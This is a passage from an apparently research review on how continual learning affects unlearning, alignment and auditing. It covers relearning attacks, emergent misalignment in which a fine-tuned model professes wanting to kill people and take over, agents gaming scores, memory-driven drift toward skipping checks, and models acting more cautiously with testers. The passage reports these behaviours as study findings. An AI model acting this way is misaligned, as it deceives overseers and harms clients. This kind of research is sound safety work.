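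This problem can arise in a continual learner without any attacker. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* notes that even training on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning, and a continual learner keeps training on new tasks. In March the supplier might remove its model's knowledge of Mrs Hale, then find that the April update has restored it. The supplier would have to repeat the relearning test after each update, or at least check whether ordinary training restores the knowledge. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) includes both kinds of check, retraining its models on either ten examples from the forget set or 1,000 from the retain set.

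### Fresh networks and filtered data

Lee and colleagues based a method for removing knowledge on their finding about random starting weights. A developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, which suppresses the unwanted knowledge. The developer then uses distillation, training a new network to copy the suppressed model's outputs on general text. Because the suppressed knowledge hardly affects those outputs, the new network learns little of it.

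Training a network from random weights is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

w_start = (1 − α) w_suppressed + αβN

N is random noise and β sets its strength. When α is 0, the developer starts from an exact copy, and a higher α destroys more of what the copy contains. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. Producing it took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation needed to train such a model and required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

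The amount of unwanted knowledge that reaches the distilled network depends on how well the ordinary unlearning worked. In one experiment the model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. After unlearning with a method called RMU, it scored 62 per cent on the problems it was meant to keep and 6.8 per cent on those it was meant to forget, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent after a better method. The network distilled from the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning than the one distilled after the better method. These models were small (the language models had 100 million weights), though Lee and colleagues report that their method also helped on a benchmark of dangerous knowledge.

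No developer would pay 60 per cent of the cost of retraining whenever a client left. But developers often distil their models anyway to make them cheaper to run, and a developer that did this every six months could apply unlearning to all the departed clients' information before each distillation. Until the next distillation, it could only suppress that information.

Developers can also filter out unwanted data before training. Lee and colleagues use this as their gold standard, because a model that was never trained on the data has no knowledge of it to recover, although it can still learn the material from later training. But somebody has to label the whole training set, and Lee and colleagues consider precise filtering impractical at the scale of a modern language model. Filtering also works only for material that the developer knows in advance it won't want. That may include information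 about nerve gas, but it doesn't include Mrs Hale's preferences, which the supplier wanted until she left.

### One subnetwork for each task

A developer can make later removal easier by recording which weights store what the model learned from each task. Ozdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning*, built an image classifier that keeps such a record as it learns one task after another. Each task gets its own sparse subnetwork, a small selection of the network's weights. After training on a task, the method freezes those weights, so later tasks can use them but not change them.

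To delete a task, the operator resets the weights trained on it. Other tasks may have relied on some of these weights, so the operator retrains those for 50 steps on a small store of examples from the remaining tasks. This affected only 1 to 4 per cent of the weights.

In one experiment, the network learned 20 tasks, each with ten kinds of picture, and received three deletion requests at random points. It ended with 62.1 per cent accuracy on the remaining tasks, compared with 61.7 per cent for 20 separate networks. With all 20 tasks in place, it took up 34 megabytes, while the separate networks took up 413. Learning new tasks caused no forgetting, and each deletion lowered accuracy on the other tasks by about one percentage point or less.

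Ozdenizci and colleagues call the deletion exact, but this seems doubtful when tasks share weights. Suppose the network learns to recognise dogs and then reuses some of the dog weights to recognise horses. Deleting dogs resets the dog weights but not the horse weights, which were trained while the dog weights were in place. A network that had never seen a dog would probably have different horse weights. Some influence of the dog data would therefore remain under Bourtoule and colleagues' strict definition, just as the single weight trained on 8 and then 4 kept a trace of the 8.

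Another of their experiments avoids the problem. They divided one network among 100 tasks, with no sharing between the subnetworks. The operator knows which subnetwork holds each task, so it can erase that subnetwork instead of subtracting the task from shared weights. Deleting a task this way had no effect on the others and required no retraining. Accuracy was 83.8 per cent, compared with 86.1 per cent with sharing and 86.8 per cent for 100 separate full-sized networks. A single network of fixed size can therefore learn many tasks in sequence, keep them all, and completely delete any of them on request, which disproves any claim that neural networks in general cannot.

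The method would be harder to apply to language models. It needs a task label for each picture during training and use, it can delete only whole tasks, and the largest network tested had about 21 million weights. A supplier could treat each client as a task, but an uncompressed record of which weights belong to a client takes one bit per weight, or a gigabyte per client for a model with eight billion weights. A full set of small adapters might take a tenth of that. Much of a language model's value also comes from combining what it learns in different places, and the experiment with 100 tasks suggests that separating tasks reduces performance even for simple pictures. Nobody has shown how large the loss would be for an assistant with thousands of clients.

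### Long runs of deletion requests

Most experiments on language models involve one deletion, but a deployed system would receive many deletion requests over time. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, warns that each request often reduces utility by well over 3 per cent. If losses of even 3 per cent compound, a model would keep only about 54 per cent of its utility after 20 requests.

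The losses can also grow as deletions accumulate. Wuerkaixi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, compared deletions made one after another with the same deletions made separately, adjusting the strength so that both removed the targeted knowledge about equally well. Sequential deletions did more damage, and the damage got worse as they continued. One reason is that requests overlap. If the model unlearns "My name is Alice" and then "My name is Bob", it is trained twice against "My name is", which nobody asked it to forget.

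In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (October 2026), Belieni, Erthal and colleagues made a 1-billion-weight Llama model forget ten fictitious authors in five successive requests. Utility started at 0.60. Gradient ascent reduced it to 0.52 after one request and 0.16 after five, and training the model to answer "I don't know" reduced it to 0.04.

Their remedy prevents new deletions from disturbing earlier ones. After each request, the method stores the main directions of the activations that the forgotten text produced in each layer. If V holds these directions and G is the gradient for the next request, the method updates the weights with

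G(I − VVᵀ)

This correction removes the part of the update that would change the layer's response to text forgotten earlier. With it, gradient ascent ended at a utility of 0.46 instead of 0.16. The model forgot somewhat less with the correction, but most of the extra forgetting without it came from the general collapse.

Each stored direction leaves less room for later changes. In these experiments, each request could add up to 256 directions per layer. In the worst case, a layer with 2,048 inputs would be full after eight requests, and no later request could change it. An operator can store fewer directions, but this protects earlier deletions less well. Belieni and colleagues ran each experiment once, on models of up to three billion weights, and did no relearning tests.

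Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, tested much longer sequences, with up to 300 requests. They first taught each model invented personal details, copyrighted-style text and harmful text, and then had it forget these a little at a time. Their method, FIT, skips parts of a request that repeat earlier ones, uses a gentler algorithm when the model depends heavily on the text, and changes only the most relevant quarter of the layers. They score forgetting as

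1 − |F/F_r − 1|

with a minimum of zero. F measures how well the unlearned model reproduces the forgotten text, and F_r does the same for a model that never trained on it. The utility score makes the same comparison on the retained text, so 1 is perfect in both cases. The table shows both scores for an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

| Method | Forgetting / utility after 60 requests | After 180 | After 300 |
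|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.12 / 0.09 |
| ALKN (Wuerkaixi and colleagues) | 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| O³ | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.64 / 0.63 |
| FIT | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.71 |

Most of FIT's decline came between 60 and 120 requests, when its forgetting score fell from 0.90 to 0.75. After that, both scores roughly levelled off. The Llama model's general ability also held up well. It scored 57.0 per cent on school mathematics after 300 requests, compared with 58.8 for the model that never trained on the forgotten text. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model showed a larger gap, scoring 74.3 per cent compared with 84.8.

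The forgetting score is hard to interpret, though. If F_r is 0.40, a score of 0.73 could mean that F is 0.51 and the unlearning removed too little, or that F is 0.29 and the unlearning damaged the model. The relearning tests were also lenient. Xu and colleagues retrained the models on retained or unrelated text but never on forgotten text, because they thought an attacker wouldn't have it. Some attackers might well have part of it, as Mrs Hale's husband might have some of her emails.

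The two studies got different results for the older methods. In Xu and colleagues' tests, ALKN still had a utility score of 0.62 after 300 requests, but on Belieni and colleagues' smaller models its utility was close to zero after three requests. O³ keeps the original weights frozen and adds an adapter that switches on when a detector recognises a forbidden topic. In Belieni and colleagues' test on fictitious authors, it preserved utility almost perfectly but removed little of the targeted knowledge, because the detector missed many questions. The studies used different models, data and measures of utility, and each team was comparing rival methods with its own, so neither result settles how well these methods work.

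*ICCU* (2026) proposes that a continual unlearning method should give the same result whatever the order of deletion requests, and that a new request should neither restore knowledge already removed nor reduce the model's general ability. A continual learner needs more than these properties because it also learns between deletions. Of the experiments described here, only the one on image classifiers mixed learning and deletion in the same sequence.

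### Abilities rebuilt from harmless knowledge

Even perfect removal of harmful knowledge might not make a model safe. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose. In fields such as biology and cybersecurity, the same knowledge often has both good and bad uses, so a developer that removed all the pieces would also deny them to doctors and security engineers.

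*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) measured a simple version of this problem using family relationships. A model that has learned that Anna is Ben's mother and that Carl is Ben's full brother can deduce that Anna is Carl's mother. Fully deleting that last fact therefore requires deleting enough of the others to block the deduction, in some cases more than ten facts. The study tested four unlearning methods on four language models. No method removed at least 80 per cent of the necessary facts while keeping at least 80 per cent accuracy on the rest.

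Part of this failure is due to the methods, which damaged facts they could have left intact. A better method could damage fewer. But suppose a developer retrained a model from scratch without any text about a certain poison and kept the chemistry textbooks. The new model would meet the strictest standard of unlearning, but it might still be able to work out how to make the poison, which is what the developer wanted to prevent.

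We therefore think the objection applies mainly to using unlearning to remove abilities. This becomes harder as models get better at reasoning, because a better reasoner needs fewer pieces of knowledge. To block a dangerous ability, whether the model is frozen or still learning, a developer would have to either remove useful knowledge as well or keep that knowledge and control who can use the model and for what.

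Private facts are usually easier to isolate. Nobody can deduce from accountancy textbooks that Mrs Hale's husband reads her email. The model might still infer it if it retains from the firm's records that the firm always phoned her with bad news and emailed her about everything else, so the forget set would have to include those records too. And if her new accountant uses the same assistant, the model may learn the fact again.

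## Experiments on keeping a model aligned while it keeps learning

Continual learning can also make a model lose things its developer wants it to keep, and refusals are among the easiest to lose.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Researchers usually measure this loss by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that this rate could rise after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a particular task), even when the new data contained nothing harmful.

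Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, saw the same effect. They taught Llama 2, a model with seven billion weights, to refuse harmful requests, and then trained it on a single ordinary task. It fulfilled 66.0 per cent of harmful requests after training on 5,000 school mathematics problems, 46.4 per cent after 10,000 programming exercises, and only 6.2 per cent after training to label 5,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

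So an operator who reads through an update and finds nothing harmful still knows little about how it will affect refusals. A commercial model might hold up better than this one, which learned to refuse from a single round of training on 10,000 examples.

### Narrow training and broad misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security holes. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, saying that it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original 20 per cent rate of such answers comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions registered in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

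Aubakirova and Bornstein write that "narrow fine-tuning on benign data can produce broadly misaligned behavior", which conflates two findings. Benign data can weaken refusals, but Betley and colleagues found broad misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and did not see it in a copy trained on secure code. A later result partly supports the claim. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Taylor and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training models to exploit flaws in the scoring of their work, with no harmful content in the data. Such data isn't quite benign, since it rewards cheating, but a continual learner that trains on test scores or users' approval could easily encounter it.

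Schreiber and Goldstein also ran the largest replication so far. They trained 12 openly available models on secure code and on insecure code, twice each, and had them complete 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. An AI judge scored each completion from 0 to 10, and a model counted as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

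GPT-4o showed the effect again, but of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and a Qwen model (235 billion) showed it in both runs. Three more showed it in one run. Susceptibility rose with size (a correlation of 0.67). Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold of 200 billion weights, but two models are weak evidence for it. Other kinds of training data can misalign smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which, after medical training, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights gave misaligned answers about 42 per cent of the time, and one with eight billion did so at most 9 per cent of the time. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models with narrow medical, financial and sports training gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively. The study used these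 models as examples of the effect, so the rates don't measure how often it would happen by accident.

The effect also came late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its answers to other questions got significantly worse. Across the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping at the last safe checkpoint kept 93 per cent of the task skill on average and 75 per cent in the worst case. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the problem is an avoidable result of overtraining.

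A continual learner has no natural stopping point, however. The supplier could end each month's training early, but the next month's training would start from there, and if the data were similar, it would in effect supply the steps that had been skipped. Schreiber and Goldstein tested only one round of training. They also chose the safe checkpoints with the same benchmark they used to detect misalignment, and they counted a checkpoint as safe if they found no significant difference, though a larger test might have found one. The Qwen model that had stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one when they used prompts designed to provoke bad answers. As with unlearning, a model can stop showing a behaviour in ordinary tests without having lost it.

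In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow task. They found no strong case in which the model stayed better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. But they could predict a model's alignment scores on particular questions from the activations those questions produced before the narrow training. An operator might use such predictions to decide which questions to test after an update.

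### Why later training undoes alignment

The breadth of the damage suggests that alignment depends on a small part of the network's internal activity. Schreiber and Goldstein cite two studies that support this. Giordani and colleagues found that, along one direction in the activations, misaligned models closely resemble base models, which have had no alignment training (the similarity was 0.90, where 1 means exactly the same direction). Dunefsky and Cohan produced broad misalignment by adding a single fixed list of numbers to a model's activations. If much of a model's good behavior depends on one such direction, narrow training that disturbs it will affect answers on every subject.

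Another explanation is that models tend to return to what they learned in pre-training. Ji and colleagues (2024) compare this to elasticity. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, summarise the idea as

F ∝ |D| × ΔKL(p, p_D)

F is the pull that a dataset D exerts on the model, |D| is the dataset's size, and ΔKL is the change in how far the model's predictions, p, lie from the data's pattern, p_D. If pre-training used a million times as much text as alignment training, equal changes in KL would produce a pull towards pre-training a million times as strong as the pull towards alignment. The force is only a figure of speech, because the old data takes no part in later training. The analogy still implies that more deeply aligned models should fall back faster. Schreiber and Goldstein found something similar when they trained models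 on insecure code, which did more damage to models that were better aligned at the start. They warn that this result might reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

A pull towards pre-training can't fully explain emergent misalignment, because it should also affect a model trained on secure code.

Bach and colleagues looked for the training examples that do the damage. For each example they calculated the size of its gradient,

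G = ‖∇L(w)‖

which shows how strongly that example alone would push the weights. They then trained two models on 3,000 ordinary instructions chosen in different ways. Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, began with an attack success rate of 3.2 per cent. The rate rose to 15.1 per cent after training on the examples with the largest gradients, to 9.8 after a random selection, and to 4.9 after examples near the median. The large gradients also left the model's predictions closer to those of the base model and further from those of the aligned one, as the elastic explanation predicts.

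The examples with large gradients mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 words or pieces of words compared with 54.6 for the middle group, and they weren't about dangerous subjects. An aligned model usually explains its answers, so a training example whose whole answer is "travel expenses" produces a large gradient. But the film reviews in Alssum and colleagues' experiment also called for very short answers, and they did far less damage than the mathematics problems. The comparison isn't clean, because a model that has learned to answer in one word may have little harmful to say, but it makes us doubt that short answers are the main cause of the damage.

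The damage may also come suddenly. Bach and colleagues describe work by Peng and colleagues, who made random changes of increasing size to the weights of aligned models. Refusals stayed steady up to a point and then collapsed. An operator who tested only refusals might therefore see nothing wrong for many updates before a sharp drop. Measuring the model's distance from the point of collapse, its safety margin, could give a warning. In the experiment with ordinary instructions, Llama 3.1 kept 88 per cent of its original safety margin after training on the middle group and 72 per cent after training on the large gradients. However, the margin is an average over random directions, and training doesn't move the weights at random.

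### Replaying refusals during new training

If a model loses its refusals the same way it forgets old tasks, methods that reduce forgetting should also protect its refusals. Alssum and colleagues tested six such methods and compared some of them with defences designed for safety.

The most reliable was dark experience replay (DER). Before the new training, the operator stores some harmful requests, along with the scores z that the aligned model gives to each possible next word in its refusals. The model then trains on

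L = L_new + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is its current set of scores for a stored request x. The second term grows if the model starts to answer these requests differently. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the team stored only 250 safety examples. With 50, the attack success rate was 3.5 per cent instead of 2.3 in a test where a tenth of the training data was harmful.

A-GEM also stores examples but uses them to correct each training step. Let g be the gradient for the new task and s the gradient for the stored refusals. If g · s is negative, the step would make the refusals worse, so the method replaces g with

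g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

For example, if g is (3, −1) and s is (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The correction removes the component that would have damaged the refusals and leaves the rest of the gradient unchanged.

Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no stored examples. It penalises the model if its internal response to the new data drifts from the aligned model's. Lisa, one of the safety defences, also trains on safety data. The table shows results for Llama 2 after training on mathematics. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused after training on data that was 10 per cent harmful.

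| Method | Attack success, harmless data | With 10% harmful data | With 30% harmful data | Maths score, harmless data | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.0 | 76.7 | 84.8 | 24.8 | 1.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | – | – | 23.8 | – |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | – | 22.6 | – |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.7 | 59.9 | 20.4 | 3.0 |
| Lisa | 0.0 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
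| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 22.0 | 14.4 |

DER protected refusals even when nearly a third of the training data was harmful, and it worked on two other models. But it made the model refuse too often. A continual learner that trained on users' feedback might learn from their complaints about this to refuse less, which would counteract the replay.

LwF had the best balance until harmful data made up 20 per cent of the total, when its attack success rate jumped to 55.6 per cent. Testing it only at 10 per cent would not have revealed this risk.

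DER kept Llama 2's violation rate below 5 per cent in the mathematics test. With 5 per cent as the limit, this meets the weak standard set out earlier, a violation rate below a stated limit over N updates, but only for N = 1, because the team trained each model on only one new task after alignment. The result is still encouraging for the earlier plan, in which the supplier replays refusals it has written itself.

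### Filtering out disruptive examples

Bach and colleagues trained models on a longer sequence of general instructions, mathematics, medicine and then reading comprehension. Their method filters each batch of training data and needs no stored refusals. It first drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch's average. It then calculates the gradient of each remaining example and keeps the examples whose gradients are closest to the median, up to a fifth of the original batch.

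The table gives average attack success rates over the sequence. AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests, and HarmBench is a more varied set that includes attempts to trick the model. O-LoRA trains a separate adapter for each task and keeps the adapters from interfering with one another.

| Method | HarmBench, Llama 3.1 | AdvBench, Llama 3.1 | AdvBench, Qwen2.5 | AdvBench, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
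| Ordinary training | 27.8 | 44.2 | 36.7 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 17.2 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 11.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 31.0 | 40.2 | 17.4 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 10.0 | 23.3 | 16.5 | 6.8 |
| Gradient selection | 5.0 | 18.3 | 10.2 | 6.0 |

On HarmBench, gradient selection reduced the rate by a factor of 5.6. Part of this reduction came from discarding data, since selecting examples at random lowered the rate to 17.2 per cent. Selecting them by their gradients lowered it by a further factor of 3.4. Gradient selection also reduced ordinary forgetting. Learning medicine lowered Qwen3's mathematics score by 32.5 points under ordinary training and by 2.5 points with gradient selection.

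Even with the best method, the models became less safe. Before the sequence, Llama 3.1 fulfilled 3.2 per cent of the AdvBench requests and Qwen2.5 fulfilled 2.1 per cent, and these rates rose about fivefold. Four harmless tasks were enough to cause this, so we should not expect the filter alone to protect a model through hundreds of updates. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was safer, but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The filter adds 51 per cent to the computation. It also removes the examples that would change the model most, and some of these may be the most important for it to learn from.

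Elastic weight consolidation had mixed results in Bach and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that it does not preserve alignment, because it protects the weights that matter for tasks. It did slightly worse than ordinary training on HarmBench, by a margin that could be chance, but it halved the attack success rate for Qwen2.5. They write that it made Llama 3.1 less safe on AdvBench, but their table shows a small improvement, from 44.2 to 40.2 per cent. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, it did poorly on mathematics and well on film reviews. An operator couldn't rely on the method, but these results don't show that protecting important weights is useless, especially if the operator measures importance on refusals.

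### Repairing alignment after each update

An operator could also accept some damage and repair it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests giving a model a little character training, which reinforces its intended personality and values, every day before returning it to use. It compares this with a protocol by Jackson and colleagues (2026). Daily character training would restore the last-mover advantage, because alignment training would again come last. But the paper doesn't test this proposal, so we don't know whether the repairs would keep up with the damage over a year.

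Frequent repairs could also gradually wear away the model's abilities, since safety training causes forgetting too.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, try to reduce the loss of general abilities during safety training. Their method, OGPSA, calculates one gradient from a small sample of helpfulness data and another from a small sample of truthfulness data. It then removes the part of each safety training step that lies along these gradients. A-GEM makes the same kind of correction to protect refusals from a new task, and Belieni and colleagues used one to protect earlier deletions, while OGPSA protects general abilities from safety training. The work therefore doesn't test whether alignment survives later learning, but the method could make it possible to repair alignment with less loss of general ability.

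The team trained Qwen2.5, with seven billion weights, in two rounds of safety training. Ordinary training lowered its score for following instructions from 64.3 to 51.9, while training with OGPSA lowered it only to 64.0. Safety scores were about the same either way. The headline result, an average gain of 42.7 per cent with OGPSA instead of 34.0, is less impressive than it looks. It averages the percentage changes on ten tests, and we calculate that about six-sevenths of the difference comes from one test of factual accuracy, where the model scored 3.0 out of 100 with OGPSA and 0.5 without it.

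The protected directions also go out of date. Within a single round of training, the model scored 1.5 on that factual test when Sun and colleagues calculated the directions only once, compared with 3.4 when they recalculated them every five steps. A continual learner would presumably have to keep recalculating them for as long as it learned. A training run with recalculation took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 4 hours 5 minutes for mixing in general data and 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary safety training.

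### Larger models, cleverer attackers and other kinds of misconduct

The models in these three defence studies have between 0.5 billion and 8 billion weights. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, insecure code caused consistent misalignment only in models at least 25 times as large. The models in the defence studies may therefore be too small to show the effect, so we can't tell from these studies whether replay or gradient selection would prevent it.

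The attacks were also simple. Alssum and colleagues mixed openly harmful questions and answers into the training data, though they mention that Halawi and colleagues encoded harmful data so that moderation filters missed it. Bach and colleagues trained only on harmless data, and an attacker who knew about their filter could look for harmful examples with gradients near the median. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker could also give a continual learner the examples one at a time, which makes them harder to catch than a dataset uploaded all at once.

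All three defence studies rely heavily on how models respond to harmful requests. Bach and colleagues also measured truthfulness, which gradient selection improved a little, and Sun and colleagues included tests of stereotyping and honesty. But a model could refuse every request in HarmBench and still mislead the firm about its own error in Mrs Hale's tax return. Schreiber and Goldstein's sentence completions come closer to testing a model's values, but the two AI judges they compared agreed only moderately on the scores. A model's writing about betrayal may also be a poor predictor of how it acts when it has access to a client's bank account.

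An update gate might detect some of this without prompting the model. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Fierro and Roger (2025), who compared the change in the weights from training with a direction they associated with misalignment. A close match revealed emergent misalignment during training. The evidence so far comes from models with seven billion weights.

### Models that learn from their own answers

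A deployed system may also learn from text that it or an earlier version wrote. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether this strengthens a model's existing traits. They gave each model one of seven traits, such as flattery, contempt for humanity or a superstitious belief in luck, and then trained each generation on text from the one before. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth cycle or later.

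When each generation started from the original weights and only the text carried over, traits usually persisted or faded. Training on documents amplified a trait in 12 of 270 runs. With training on chat answers, belief in luck grew if the first model had learned from 24 examples, but almost vanished if it had learned from 26. Extreme traits tended to make the model useless; in one run, the version with the strongest belief in luck answered almost entirely in emojis.

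The results changed when the weights carried over as well. Here the team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the chosen one more likely than the rejected one. The chosen answers came from the latest version and the rejected ones from the original model, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. A mystical, gushing tone and belief in luck both grew from cycle to cycle, sometimes to an extreme. Restarting from the original weights in each cycle mostly prevented this.

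DPO includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, but in the continual version the reference was the previous cycle's model. Suppose the penalty lets a model move one unit per cycle. After ten cycles, it may be ten units from the model that evaluators tested, even though no single update looked large. A model that restarts each cycle can't move more than one unit away. An operator could instead measure every update's distance from the tested version, as the certified regions described earlier do, but the model would then have less and less room to learn.

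The experiment makes drift easy by always favoring the newest answer, which real users don't always do, and Roe and colleagues give the most detail on a model with only four billion weights. Still, the difference between continuing and restarting training is direct evidence that continual training can cause a kind of drift that restarting each time mostly avoids.

### Drift in notes, tools and routines

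Freezing the weights doesn't prevent all drift. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) studied agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) that improve themselves by training on their own output, collecting memories, making tools or reorganising their work. Self-training weakened safety even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. Agents that built up memories also became less safe, and some learned to pursue a good score at the expense of the task. The paper's hypothesis is that they relied too much on what had worked before without checking whether it was right. Even a harmless-looking change to an agent's routine, such as adding a step that combines several answers, could make unsafe behaviour more common.

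The paper adds a short round of safety training after self-training to address the damage self-training causes. It also proposes, but does not test, scanning each new tool for security flaws and having another model check it again before reuse.

Examples in a model's input can also cause emergent misalignment, without any training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments by Afonin and colleagues (2025), who put examples of bad medical or security advice into a model's input. The models then gave misaligned answers to other questions between 2 and 17 per cent of the time, while examples of insecure code had no such effect. These rates are mostly lower than those from changing the weights, but the experiments used different models and questions, so they don't measure how much safer it is to put examples in the input than to train on them. An assistant's notes are part of its input too, so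 a memory full of bad examples might also cause misalignment.

Text memory has a clearer advantage when something goes wrong, because the operator can remove the bad notes and keep the good ones, provided it finds every copy of the bad ones. A missed copy could matter, because in Roe and colleagues' experiments with fresh weights, text alone could keep a trait going for at least 20 generations.

The operator also has to recognise which notes are bad. Suppose the accountants' assistant writes, "Client disliked being asked for receipts. Approved the claim without them. Client was pleased." The note is true, and the assistant may have had a good reason to approve that claim. After fifty such notes, the assistant might stop asking anyone for receipts, and a monitor that read the notes one at a time could have passed them all.

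## Proofs and experiments on auditing a model that changes

Before examiners can judge an assistant that keeps learning, they have to know which version to examine. Aubakirova and Bornstein write that a continuously updating model "can't be versioned, regression-tested, or certified once". Versioning and regression testing are possible, but certification is a problem, mostly because of cost and delay.

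### Every checkpoint is a frozen model

Training changes the weights in steps, and they stay fixed between steps. Even a model that learned from every sentence it read would pass through a series of exact, separate states. The operator can save any of these states as a numbered checkpoint and run it again a year later. The operator can also publish a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly differ if even one weight had changed.

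Storing checkpoints is affordable. A model with eight billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, so a supplier that saved a checkpoint every six hours would need about 23 terabytes a year, which fits on a few large hard drives. The supplier would also have to record which version gave each answer.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises a better objection, that there is no natural boundary between versions. "GPT-4-0613" refers to a specific model, but it isn't obvious whether a model becomes a new version after learning from a million conversations or ten million. An operator can settle this with a rule, such as serving only saved checkpoints and counting each one as a new version. The version number then identifies the weights exactly, though it doesn't show how much they differ from the previous ones.

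Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check that what used to work still works. Saved checkpoints make this possible and also help to trace faults. Suppose the accountants' assistant has begun to leave a form out of tax returns, and the supplier has saved a checkpoint every six hours for a year, 1,460 in all. The supplier can test the middle checkpoint, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This finds the first faulty version in at most eleven tests, provided the fault persisted once it appeared. The supplier can then read the six hours of data behind that update. The Oxford initiative worries that nobody will be able to tell whether a model's original training or its later learning caused an accident. This kind of search would often help, though not much with a fault that built up gradually over hundreds of updates.

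### The cost of testing every version

A certificate for one checkpoint doesn't cover the next, except within the small certified regions described earlier. The operator therefore has to keep testing.

Suppose a full safety test takes three days and the model updates every six hours, so that it has updated twelve times by the time the first test finishes. If the supplier releases each version immediately, users have each one for six hours, and its test result comes 66 hours after the supplier has replaced it. A failed test would then mainly help the supplier decide which users to warn.

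The supplier could instead hold back each version until it passes. To test every version, it would have to run twelve tests at a time, and users would always have a model about three days behind. It could also test one version at a time and skip the eleven in between. That would take about 122 tests a year instead of 1,460, but users' model would be between three and six days behind. An accountant could accept that delay, but a system that defends a bank against new cyberattacks might not be much use even three days late.

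Failures add to the work. By the time the testers find a fault, the model has learned for another three days from the faulty weights. The supplier must either go back and repeat that learning without whatever caused the fault, or show that the later versions no longer have the fault.

Chan points out that the difficulty depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. She imagines every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. She also imagines half of the world's adults having a personal assistant that keeps learning about them. If an operator tests every version, the number of tests in progress at any moment is

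N × T / U

where N is the number of models, T is how long a test takes and U is the time between updates. For one model in the example above, this is 12. For a million personal models it is 12 million. Even if a test cost only a dollar, the bill would come to four million dollars a day, or about 1.5 billion a year. Updating once a week would bring it down to 52 million.

Testing a random sample would take much less work. If 3,000 models all passed, about 1,000 of the million could still be faulty, by the 3/n limit given earlier. A regulator might accept that, but the sample provides little evidence about any particular person's assistant, which has learned things that no other assistant has.

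### Tests that could keep pace

Chan presented her analysis in a keynote at a continual learning conference in 2025 and updated it in February 2026. She worries about the burden of repeating evaluations designed for a static model, and also that a model may learn to fit them, especially when the feedback is implicit. If an assistant learns from whatever seems to satisfy the people it talks to, and some of those people are testers, it also learns from the tests. The Oxford initiative describes one possible result, in which the model learns to be cautious when questions are formal and systematic, and so becomes more careful with testers than with clients.

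Testers can avoid this by questioning a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and then deleting it, so the model that goes on learning never receives the questions. But the results can still influence that model indirectly. If the supplier keeps only the versions that pass the same 50 prompts, it selects for models that pass those prompts, whether or not they are safer in other ways. Writing new questions for each round would reduce the problem, at some expense.

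Chan suggests two techniques that might still work on a changing model. One is an activation probe, a small classifier that monitors the model's internal activations while it answers. A simple probe calculates

s = v · h + b

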